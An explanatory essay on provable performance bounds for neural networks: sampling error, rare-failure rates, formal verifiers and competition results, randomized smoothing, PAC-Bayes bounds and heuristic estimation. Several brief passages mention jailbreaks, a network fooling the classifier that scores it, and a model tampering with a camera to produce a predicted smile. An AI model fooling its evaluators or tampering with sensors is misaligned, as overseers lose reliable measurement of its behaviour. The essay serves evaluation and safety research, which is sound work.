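# Provable performance bounds for neural networks from efficient estimation with error guarantees

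## What is being bounded, and what sampling already guarantees

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the function does some job well. Its performance is nearly always measured as an average, such as the share of photographs it labels correctly or the fraction of requests that draw a harmful reply. Running the network on every possible input would give the exact average, but outside toy cases there are far too many inputs. A provable performance bound is a statement about the average that comes with a guarantee on its error and takes far less computation than exhaustive testing. Random testing already provides such statements with little computation, so it is the standard that any more sophisticated method has to meet.

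### The average in question

Much of the mathematics concerns a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and repeats this with a new matrix for each hidden layer. A final matrix produces the output. Width is the number of entries, or units, in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The most common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Often the network also adds a constant, the bias, to each entry before applying the ReLU.

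The expected performance of a fixed network M is E[f(M(x))], the average score over inputs x drawn from a distribution D, where the score f turns an output into a number. When the score is accuracy, it also depends on the correct label, so *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) writes the statement to be proved as E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, where t is the input, l is its label and b is the bound. Any score can be used if it can be specified formally.

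The network stays fixed throughout. A large part of deep learning theory instead fixes the input and averages over all the weights that a random initialisation might have produced. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes the weights of one particular network as given and estimates its average output over inputs. Statistical physicists call this a quenched average, and the average over weights an annealed one. The paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation behind much of the work on this problem.

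A network small enough to solve by hand shows what the quantity looks like. It has a single input x, drawn from the standard Gaussian distribution, and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The first equals x when x is positive and the second equals −x when x is negative, so their sum is |x|. The next layer subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU, which makes the output

y = ReLU(|x| − 1).

About 68% of the time, x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is zero. Otherwise, the output is how far x lies outside that range. The score is the output itself. By symmetry, its mean is twice the integral of (x − 1)φ(x) from 1 to infinity, where φ is the Gaussian density. This equals 2 × (φ(1) − P(x > 1)) = 2 × (0.2420 − 0.1587), or about 0.167. A similar integral gives a variance of about 0.123. For a network with millions of weights and thousands of inputs, nobody can do the integral, so it has to be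 estimated.

### What random sampling delivers

Monte Carlo sampling is the obvious estimate: draw N inputs independently from D, run the network on each, and average the scores. Its error takes three lines to work out, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Error Estimates for the Monte Carlo Method* goes through them. Let each score have mean μ and variance σ². The error of the average is the sum of the N deviations from μ, divided by N. Square that and take its expectation: the N squared terms contribute σ² apiece, and the cross terms vanish because the draws are independent. This leaves Nσ²/N², so

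mean squared error = σ²/N.

The square root, σ/√N, is the standard error, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many runs. For the tiny network, a standard error of 0.01 requires 0.123/N = 0.0001, or about 1,230 runs. Wu and colleagues divide the mean squared error (MSE) by the variance of one run, which makes the normalised error of N samples exactly 1/N. Another method with a normalised error of one in a million is therefore as accurate as a million samples.

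The main strength of sampling is that σ²/N contains neither the number of inputs to the network nor the number of its weights. Carnegie Mellon University's course notes *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024) expl
ains that the effort of ordinary numerical integration typically grows exponentially with dimension, while the error of simulation does not depend on dimension. Network size affects only the compute each run takes. An MLP with four hidden layers and width 256 (the size in Wu and colleagues' main comparison) has five 256 × 256 weight matrices, and one pass through them takes roughly 655,000 floating-point operations (FLOPs).

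A standard error describes the typical miss and sets no limit on a bad one. For a limit, the usual tool is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, gives the general form for sums of bounded independent variables; for the average of N scores that all lie between 0 and 1 it becomes

P(|estimate − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

Suppose we want the estimate to fall within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence. Setting t = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives N = ln(40)/0.0002, about 18,400 runs. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) states the same result as an interval of ±1.358/√N around the measured score. On the width-256 network, those runs take about 12 billion FLOPs, a small amount of computation for a laptop.

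Three changes raise the sample count from 1,230 to 18,400. The tiny network's variance is 0.123, but a score between 0 and 1 can have a variance as high as 0.25, which raises the count for a standard error of 0.01 to 2,500. Asking for 95% confidence, with the usual Gaussian approximation, raises it to about 9,600. The remaining factor of about two comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no approximation and holds for every score between 0 and 1. The inequality does not apply to the mean of the tiny network's output, because that output has no upper limit. It does apply to a score that is 1 when the output is positive and 0 otherwise, whose true average is about 0.317.

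### Failures too rare to turn up

An absolute error of 0.01 is fine for an accuracy of 93%, but useless for a failure that should happen less than once in a million runs. Estimating a rate that small by sampling takes too many runs to be efficient.

Suppose N runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is p ≈ 3/N. Three hundred runs without a failure therefore give an upper limit of about 1%. Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975.

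The rule also gives the number of runs needed to support a claim. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. Safety tests of AI models use far fewer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes the example of AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 prompts, where a perfect record limits the harm rate only to a little under 0.6%. Kaur also compares harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A perfect record is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so it barely helps distinguish them. The same test is quite informative at a harm rate of 1%, so the difficulty is with rare harms, not with benchmarks in general.

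Finding an upper limit on p is also easier than estimating p. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that in ordinary software a failure affecting one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to show up even once, and many more to measure precisely. To estimate p with a relative error of r, sampling needs about (1 − p)/(pr²) runs, which grows without bound as p shrinks. Suppose an output above 4 counts as a disaster in the tiny network. That requires |x| > 5, which has a probability of about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. A million runs will more often than not contain no disaster, and estimating its probability with a relative error of 10% takes around 174 million runs.

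With far fewer than 1/p runs, the sample average is almost always exactly zero. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that sampling then cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Whenever p is below 1/(N + 1), sampling also has a larger expected squared error, p(1 − p)/N, than guessing zero without running anything, which has a squared error of p².

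Failure rates in this range occur in practice. On one template of school mathematics problems that language models had nearly mastered, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated a failure rate of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Plain sampling would need about 390,000 runs to estimate the first rate to within 10% of its value. The study instead used importance sampling, which draws likely failures more often and then corrects for the oversampling. When a model never failed in a million evaluations, the study reported an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million, which is the 3/N calculation with 3 replaced by 5.3 for 99.5% confidence.

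Wu and Hilton argue that even a failure this rare can matter, because inputs that are rare under the test distribution can become common under another one, especially when someone is looking for them. People who write jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training) look for such inputs.

### What a guarantee ranges over

"The error is at most 0.01" can mean quite different things depending on where the uncertainty is, and people confuse results in this field by missing these differences.

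A worst-case bound is a theorem about the given network, so it holds with certainty. For the tiny network, one such bound follows from (|x|/2 − 1)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to |x| − 1 ≤ x²/4. The output therefore never exceeds x²/4, and since the average of x² is 1, the mean output is at most 0.25. This proof requires no runs of the network, but the bound is about 50% above the true mean of 0.167. Bounds that track the range of each unit through the layers are likewise certain but loose. Gross and colleagues also count running the network on every input as a proof. This gives the exact answer, but the proof is prohibitively long for all but very small input spaces.

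Sampling gives a guarantee that holds with high probability over the randomly drawn inputs. Ray and Thakkar state explicitly that their probability is over the random draws and the algorithm's own coin flips, while the program under test is fixed. The guarantee therefore covers every network, including one built by an adversary, and fails only if the draw is unlucky. In the Hoeffding example, going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence raises the count only from 18,400 runs to about 72,500, whereas the count grows much faster as the required precision increases.

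An average-case guarantee bounds an estimator's error averaged over networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues prove that, for an estimator G that takes a network's weights θ as input, the expected value of (G(θ) − E[M_θ(x)])² over a random draw of θ is small. G can be deterministic, in which case rerunning it on a network where it fails reproduces the failure. Such failures cannot be common. If the average squared error is 0.0001, then at most 1% of networks can have an error of 0.1 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average over 0.0001. But that 1% is a share of randomly drawn networks, so the guarantee does not cover a trained network, whose weights are not a random draw.

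The guarantees also differ in what they require of the input distribution D. Sampling requires only independent draws from D and a way to score each output, so D can be a black box. The result then holds only for D, which is why Kaur lists as a separate requirement that test inputs represent the inputs met in deployment. A proof, or an estimate deduced from the weights, generally requires a description of D that can be used in calculations. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where this is realistic. Their own theorem assumes Gaussian inputs in addition to its assumption about the weights. They consider distributions known only through examples an open challenge.

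Every method needs a score. "Harmful" has no formula, so in practice a second model has to classify the outputs. Any guarantee then applies to the classifier's labels, and a network that can fool the classifier can score very well and still behave badly.

### Why the weights might help

Sampling uses only the network's inputs and outputs, although its owner has all the weights. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out, from the weights and internal activity, which algorithm the network runs. Researchers have mostly pursued it to help people understand models. For performance bounds, the hope is that knowing the algorithm reduces the number of cases a calculation has to cover.

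The weights of the tiny network show that its output exceeds 4 exactly when |x| exceeds 5. A table of the Gaussian distribution then gives the probability of this as 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ without running the network, whereas sampling needed 174 million runs for a rougher answer. Ray and Thakkar give a less trivial example, a program with a fault that can occur only on inputs of 50 or more. A single call to an automated solver proves that all smaller inputs, which make up 99.43% of the distribution, take the safe branch, so all the samples can be drawn from the remaining 0.57%.

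ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a more extreme example, in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 3 million in total. ARC does not expect the structure of real networks to be this easy to understand. It imagines that an algorithm would read explanations written in a formal language, which might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person.

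All of the saving in that example comes from assuming that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A few million ordinary samples would probably have revealed that error.

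## Worst-case certification from the architecture alone

General-purpose tools called verifiers prove worst-case bounds for a neural network without anyone first working out what the network has learned. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a property the output should have, and the verifier tries to prove that the property holds everywhere in the region. It applies fixed rules to the weights of each type of layer, so its strategy is the same for an image classifier and an aircraft controller. Gross and colleagues contrast this with their own approach, which builds a proof around the algorithm that a particular network has learned.

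### Intervals and linear bounds

The simplest technique is interval propagation, which replaces each input and activation with a range of possible values. If a layer's inputs have ranges with centres c and radii δ, multiplying by the weight matrix W gives ranges with centres Wc and radii |W|δ, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying a ReLU to both ends of each range gives the range of its output. Every unit's true value is guaranteed to lie in its range, and the whole calculation takes about as much compute as two runs of the network.

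The network y = ReLU(|x| − 1) outputs 0 for every x from −1 to 1. To bound its output, the calculation first gives the hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) the range [0, 1] each. Their sum, which equals |x|, gets [0, 2], subtracting 1 gives [−1, 1], and the last ReLU gives [0, 1]. An output of 1 would need both hidden units to equal 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The calculation allows this because it keeps a separate range for each unit, without using the fact that both depend on the same x.

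Linear relaxation keeps that record by bounding each unit with a linear function of the input instead of a constant. Between −1 and 1, the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints, so

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding these cancels x and leaves ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1. The input to the last ReLU is therefore at most 0, so the output is exactly 0.

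When a unit's input z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper bound is the line u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the slope affects how tight the final bound is. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, currently the most successful verifier, tightens such bounds by gradient ascent.

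### Why interval bounds loosen with depth

Interval propagation loses little precision on the tiny network because the network has so few layers. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out this loss of precision exactly for networks without ReLUs, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. If there are two matrices and every input entry can move by up to ε, the tightest correct output ranges have radii equal to ε times the row sums of |W₂W₁|. Interval propagation instead gives ε times the row sums of |W₂||W₁|. These radii are larger because taking absolute values first stops positive and negative terms from cancelling, as they largely do in W₂W₁.

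The effect is easy to estimate for random Gaussian weights. A sum of n terms with random signs is typically of order √n, while the sum of their absolute values is of order n. Each matrix after the first makes the ranges too wide by a further factor of about √(2n/π), which is 12.8 at width 256. Five 256 × 256 matrices in a row give ranges about 27,000 times too wide. Mao and colleagues prove that tightness at initialisation falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, and their experiments support this for ReLU networks.

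Training with the interval bound in the objective can undo much of this, because the weights settle into sign patterns with little cancellation and the bounds become almost exact. But this severely restricts the weights. For two layers whose product is a d × d matrix, exact bounds generally leave only 2d − 1 of the product's d² signs free. Mao and colleagues offer this restriction as an explanation for the lower accuracy of networks trained this way.

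No training method removes all of this weakness. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove that for any ReLU network classifying three points on a line, interval propagation fails to prove some valid robustness statement about them. They also show that no network with one hidden layer can classify nine points, placed at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, so that interval propagation proves each label holds within a distance of 1/2 of its point. Networks with one hidden layer can be this robust, but interval propagation cannot prove it.

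### Splitting into cases

Linear relaxation can fail too. For x between −1 and 1, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) equals 0 when x is negative and −x when x is positive, so it never exceeds 0. At x = 0, however, the upper line for the first unit equals 1/2 and the lower line for the second equals 0, so even the best choice of slopes gives an upper bound of 1/2.

Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this. On each half, each ReLU is either always on or always off, so the function is linear and its maximum is exactly 0. Branch and bound repeats this kind of split. The verifier computes a bound and, if it is too loose to prove the property, picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and makes one subproblem for each sign. It drops every subproblem whose bound proves the property and splits the rest. The search ends with a proof when no subproblems remain, or with a counterexample when it finds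 an input that breaks the property. Given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, the search always reaches one of these two outcomes for a ReLU network.

To determine whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output, a verifier may have to consider an enormous number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on/off patterns. Given the right pattern, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to show that the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. It is also NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Earlier proofs of this had flaws, according to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), but the result is still correct. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves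 that the problem remains NP-complete when every layer has only four units, provided the network can be deep.

One of the competition's benchmarks consists of logical formulas converted into networks with one hidden layer. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula. Four verifiers solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables. Unless P = NP, NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but it doesn't rule out methods that are fast on the networks people want to check.

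### What verifiers can do in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers on common problems every year since 2020. Participation grew from eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 13 tools in 2026. The 2026 main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks, with a time limit for each problem. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

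α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 problems, about 94%. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers marked one of its results incorrect. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The winner's results on five of the 24 benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
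|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Turn advice is acceptable over a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | All points in a box around a sentence's rewordings get the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | Label survives small changes to one, several or all pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
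| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives small changes to all pixel values | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives changes of up to 1/255 to all pixel values | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and verifying them originally took from seconds to days. Three tools now solve all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, often in a few seconds, because good bounds rule out nearly all of the 10⁹⁰ activation patterns without examining them.

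A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems are easier because they let only a single pixel change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder, partly because attention involves more complicated nonlinear functions than the ReLU. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so false reports of proofs could go unnoticed there, and ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere.

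The solve rates also depend on how the designers chose the problems. They left out CIFAR-100 images that basic linear relaxation could already verify, so the 80% solve rate understates how many ordinary images the tool can handle. The safeNLP proofs cover only a small classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units, not the language model that first turns each sentence into the numbers the classifier receives.

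### From one neighbourhood to an average

Most of the image properties in the competition are local, meaning that they concern the neighbourhood of one input. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) explains why such properties are attractive. Nobody can write a formula for when a picture shows a dog, and the network would hardly be needed if someone could, but "small changes do not alter the label" can be written as a simple formula. Verifiers can also prove properties over a whole input space when it has few dimensions. One benchmark covers every state of control systems with two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of its problems.

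Proofs about individual input regions can be combined to bound an average over all inputs. For the tiny network with Gaussian input, linear relaxation proves that the output is 0 whenever x is between −1 and 1. x falls in that range with probability 68.3%, so the output is positive at most 31.7% of the time. This bound uses only one region and equals the exact probability.

With images the regions are far too small for this. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and letting each one move by 2/255 in either direction gives a box that fills about 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³ of the space of possible images. Real photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space, but nobody has a formula for their distribution, so nobody can calculate what share of them a given box contains.

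In practice, researchers sample images and try to certify each one. Ladner and colleagues include results for several networks designed to be easy to verify. One of them labels 83.5% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proves that the label stays correct under every change of up to 2/255. On another 6.6%, it reached the limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer. A similar network has an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5% for changes of up to 8/255.

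Certified accuracy therefore combines a proof, which is certain within each box, and a statistical guarantee, which extends the result to images outside the test set. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 independently drawn images determine the certified share to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The proofs matter when an adversary can choose the change to an image. They add nothing to an estimate of average accuracy on ordinary images, which the same 10,000 images put at 83.5% with the same margin.

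### Proving bounds on a probability

Probabilistic verification, also called quantitative verification, bounds average-case behavior directly. Given a network and an input distribution with a known formula, it proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that a property holds. One approach extends branch and bound. It divides the input space into regions and keeps splitting those it can't decide. It adds up the probability of the regions where it has proved that the property always holds, and separately of those where it has proved that the property never holds. If these totals are 0.90 and 0.04, the probability that the property holds is between 0.90 and 0.96.

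This is a worst-case bound on the average performance of the actual network, which is what one would want, but it can take a lot of computation to obtain. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes the computation needed for probabilistic branch and bound as exponential in high dimensions. Halving the range of every input once produces 32 boxes for ACAS Xu and about 10⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR image. *BaB-prob* (2025) instead splits on the numbers entering the ReLUs, which avoids dividing the input space one coordinate at a time, but the number of ReLU on/off patterns can also grow exponentially.

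### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gets around the difficulty of analysing a large network by certifying a different classifier. Starting from any network f, it defines a smoothed classifier whose answer at x is the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to x. The noise blurs the boundaries between labels, so the smoothed answer cannot change abruptly. *Position* (2025) gives the radius within which it cannot change at all:

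r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ is a lower confidence limit on the probability of the most common label, p₂ is an upper limit for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a Gaussian curve. Both limits come from running f on many noisy copies of x. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64, measured as straight-line distance. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label with the same σ, the 3/N rule allows at most a 0.03% chance of any other label, which gives a radius of about 1.7. Larger radii need many more runs or more noise.

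The method treats f as a black box, so the network's size and architecture affect only the computation needed for each run. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that standard certification typically takes tens of thousands of runs per input. Their method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation, which reduces the computation nearly tenfold. The certificate holds with high confidence for the smoothed classifier around one input, but does not apply to f itself. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the smoothed classifier often performs poorly because ordinary networks perform poorly on inputs with Gaussian noise. Training f on noisy inputs improves the smoothed classifier's performance.

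*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the mathematics behind smoothing also limits how much the expected value of any bounded function can change when the input distribution shifts. Suppose a network fails on one in a million inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. If the whole distribution moves by a distance of 1, the failure rate can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) + 1), or about 87 in a million. This bound holds for the original network, whatever its weights, but only for Gaussian inputs and shifts of this kind. It also requires a good estimate of the original failure rate, which takes a lot of computation to get by sampling.

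### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds cover average performance over the whole distribution and use the training data as evidence. They limit the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new ones, which is usually higher because training selected the network for doing well on the training examples. Before seeing the data, one fixes a prior, a probability distribution over possible networks. With high probability over the draw of the training data, the true error is then at most the training error plus a penalty that grows as the result of training moves away from the prior. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) emphasises that the bound holds for any selection procedure.

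A simple version follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For one network fixed in advance, the chance that its true error exceeds its error on n examples by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). Now choose a code that describes every possible network in bits, and allow a network with an ℓ-bit description a failure probability of δ × 2^(−ℓ). For a suitable code, these probabilities add up to at most δ. Solving for t gives a penalty of

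√((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

which holds for all the networks at once, including whichever one training selects.

With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has a penalty of 0.24. A network with a million 32-bit weights and no compression has a penalty of about 15. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the second network's bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues that many standard bounds are vacuous because modern models have a huge number of parameters.

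Researchers have obtained useful bounds by changing the network or describing it more cleverly. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the work back to a 2017 result by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy for a small network whose weights were drawn at random from a distribution they had optimised. Later bounds apply to compressed versions of large language models, such as LLaMA 2 with its weights rounded to two bits, and may not hold for the originals. The 2026 work on reinforcement learning compresses only the change that training made to an existing model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies bounds of this type to models that grade other models' answers.

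A PAC-Bayes guarantee needs no fresh data, so it is useful when every available example was used for training. With 10,000 fresh examples, ordinary sampling gives a much smaller margin of error and applies to the original network, without requiring compression or a prior.

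## Estimating by presuming independence (2022)

Interval propagation gives loose bounds because it allows for combinations of activations that never occur together. People who estimate informally instead treat two quantities as unrelated until someone notices a relation, and then they correct the estimate. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm with precise rules could reason this way. They worked at ARC and had neural networks in mind, for which they doubted that formal proofs were a realistic goal.

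The leading example comes from number theory. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but if the two events were independent, there would be about N/ln² N such pairs. This first estimate needs correcting because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes then lowers the estimate. Together, the known corrections raise the first estimate by about 30%, and the result appears to match actual counts.

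The same first guess is badly wrong for x and x + 1. It again predicts infinitely many prime pairs, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. The calculation assigns a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs because it accounts for chance but not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a relation between the two numbers.

Corrections don't always move an estimate towards the truth either. The equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no positive whole-number solutions, but Christiano and colleagues start with a 2.8% chance that one exists. Checking a small case lowers this to 2.3%, and recognising that every multiple of a solution is also a solution lowers it to 1.4%. Two further corrections, both legitimate, raise it to 2.2%.

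A neural network is more like a logic circuit than like the primes. One of the paper's circuits has three random input bits and outputs 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is on. Treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives each AND gate a 3/8 chance of being on and the output a 30/64 chance of being 1, or about 0.47. The true probability is lower, at 0.25, because the AND gates share an input and so agree more often than independent gates would.

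### What a heuristic estimator should do

A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and outputs a best guess G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). An argument is a formal observation relevant to Y, and can be a proof. Unlike a proof checker, the estimator gives an answer even when the arguments don't determine Y. It only has to account for the arguments it receives, and finding good ones is a separate task.

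*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no arguments, the estimate is 4.5 for each of the 20 digits, or 90 in total. A calculation showing that the first of these digits is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Another showing that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all 20 calculations, the estimate is 78, which is the exact sum.

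Unlike sampling, such an estimator never uses the known digits to change its guess for the unknown ones. Suppose a circuit has 2ⁿ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all of the 100 that someone has tried. Sampling would put the average output close to 1. The estimator corrects only those 100 terms out of 2ⁿ, so for large n its estimate stays near 1/2 until it is given an argument identifying what in the circuit's structure favours 1. Replacing the random inputs with a fixed pseudorandom list would make sampling deterministic, but it would still draw conclusions about unseen inputs from seen ones.

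Christiano, Neyman and Xu admitted that the 100 runs may be more convincing. They wanted the other kind of estimate for two reasons: it can work for probabilities far too small to measure by sampling, and it depends on the mechanism that produces the output. They hoped to use this dependence on mechanism to distinguish between two models that both predict a smiling face on camera, one because someone will be smiling and the other because someone will tamper with the camera.

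They listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y).
- Given a proof that X ≥ 0, some argument keeps the estimate of X from going negative, whatever other arguments accompany it.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument relates X to Y, then G(XY) = G(X)G(Y).

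The fourth and last properties are informal, since nobody had defined "irrelevant" or "relates". The authors knew of no estimator with all six.

The paper deliberately does not require each new argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can make it much worse still, and the paper constructs sums for which even a debate between two opposed sides drives the estimate to infinity. A heuristic estimate therefore shouldn't be trusted more than the process that selected its arguments.

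### Requirements that conflict

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) works out how much of this an efficient program can do for circuits. Neyman's algorithm satisfies linearity and respects proofs. It collects every linear constraint that the arguments prove, adds the constraints that link versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed, and finds estimates that satisfy them all. But its estimates of probabilities can fall below 0 or above 1. Neyman proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can satisfy linearity, respect proofs, and keep these estimates between 0 and 1 unless P = PP. If P = PP, there would be a fast way to decide whether any circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, and few computer scientists expect one to exist.

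A simpler estimator in the same thesis is useful but can also have this defect. It applies to logical formulas with ten variables and five clauses, where each clause fails on one input in eight. The first guess for the share of inputs that satisfy a formula is the average, (7/8)⁵, or about 51%. For each variable, Neyman computes how this average changes given which clauses contain the variable and which contain its negation, then adds up the ten changes. On 10,000 random formulas, the resulting estimates explained 78% of the variance in the true shares, but the estimate for a particular formula can be negative.

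The 2024 paper by Christiano, Hilton and colleagues tried a different requirement, that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable from the arguments it already has. In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations says that today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation equals today's expectation. The corresponding rule is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is a subset of the arguments Π. In the example with square roots, the estimate after the first calculation might be anything from 85.5 to 94.5, but the best guess for it beforehand is 90. A related rule, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with any estimate made from fewer arguments. If they were correlated, adding a multiple of the second estimate to the first would improve it.

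Both rules are appealing but hard to use. A program could satisfy them by detecting expressions that contain its own code and treating those as special cases, without estimating anything else sensibly. The rules also give little guidance on what the program should output for an ordinary sum or product, because they concern only its estimates of its own output.

The paper therefore replaced the outer G with a true average over some distribution of expressions. It called an estimator accurate with respect to a predictor X if the estimator's error is uncorrelated with X over that distribution. Linear regression has this property if its coefficients can be computed. For the expected product of several correlated Gaussian variables, computing them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. For the permanent of a matrix (a sum of products like the determinant,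 but without the minus signs), the coefficients can be computed, but the estimate can be negative for a matrix with no negative entries. The paper abandoned accuracy as the right definition and left the question open. Accuracy would also have been a weak guarantee by itself, because an estimator that outputs the overall average for every expression has an average error of zero, however far off it is on each one.

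### Means and covariances through a ReLU

For neural networks, useful estimates don't have to wait for a general theory. Suppose the input z to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Writing z = μ + σu, with u a standard Gaussian, and integrating over the values of u that make z positive gives

E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

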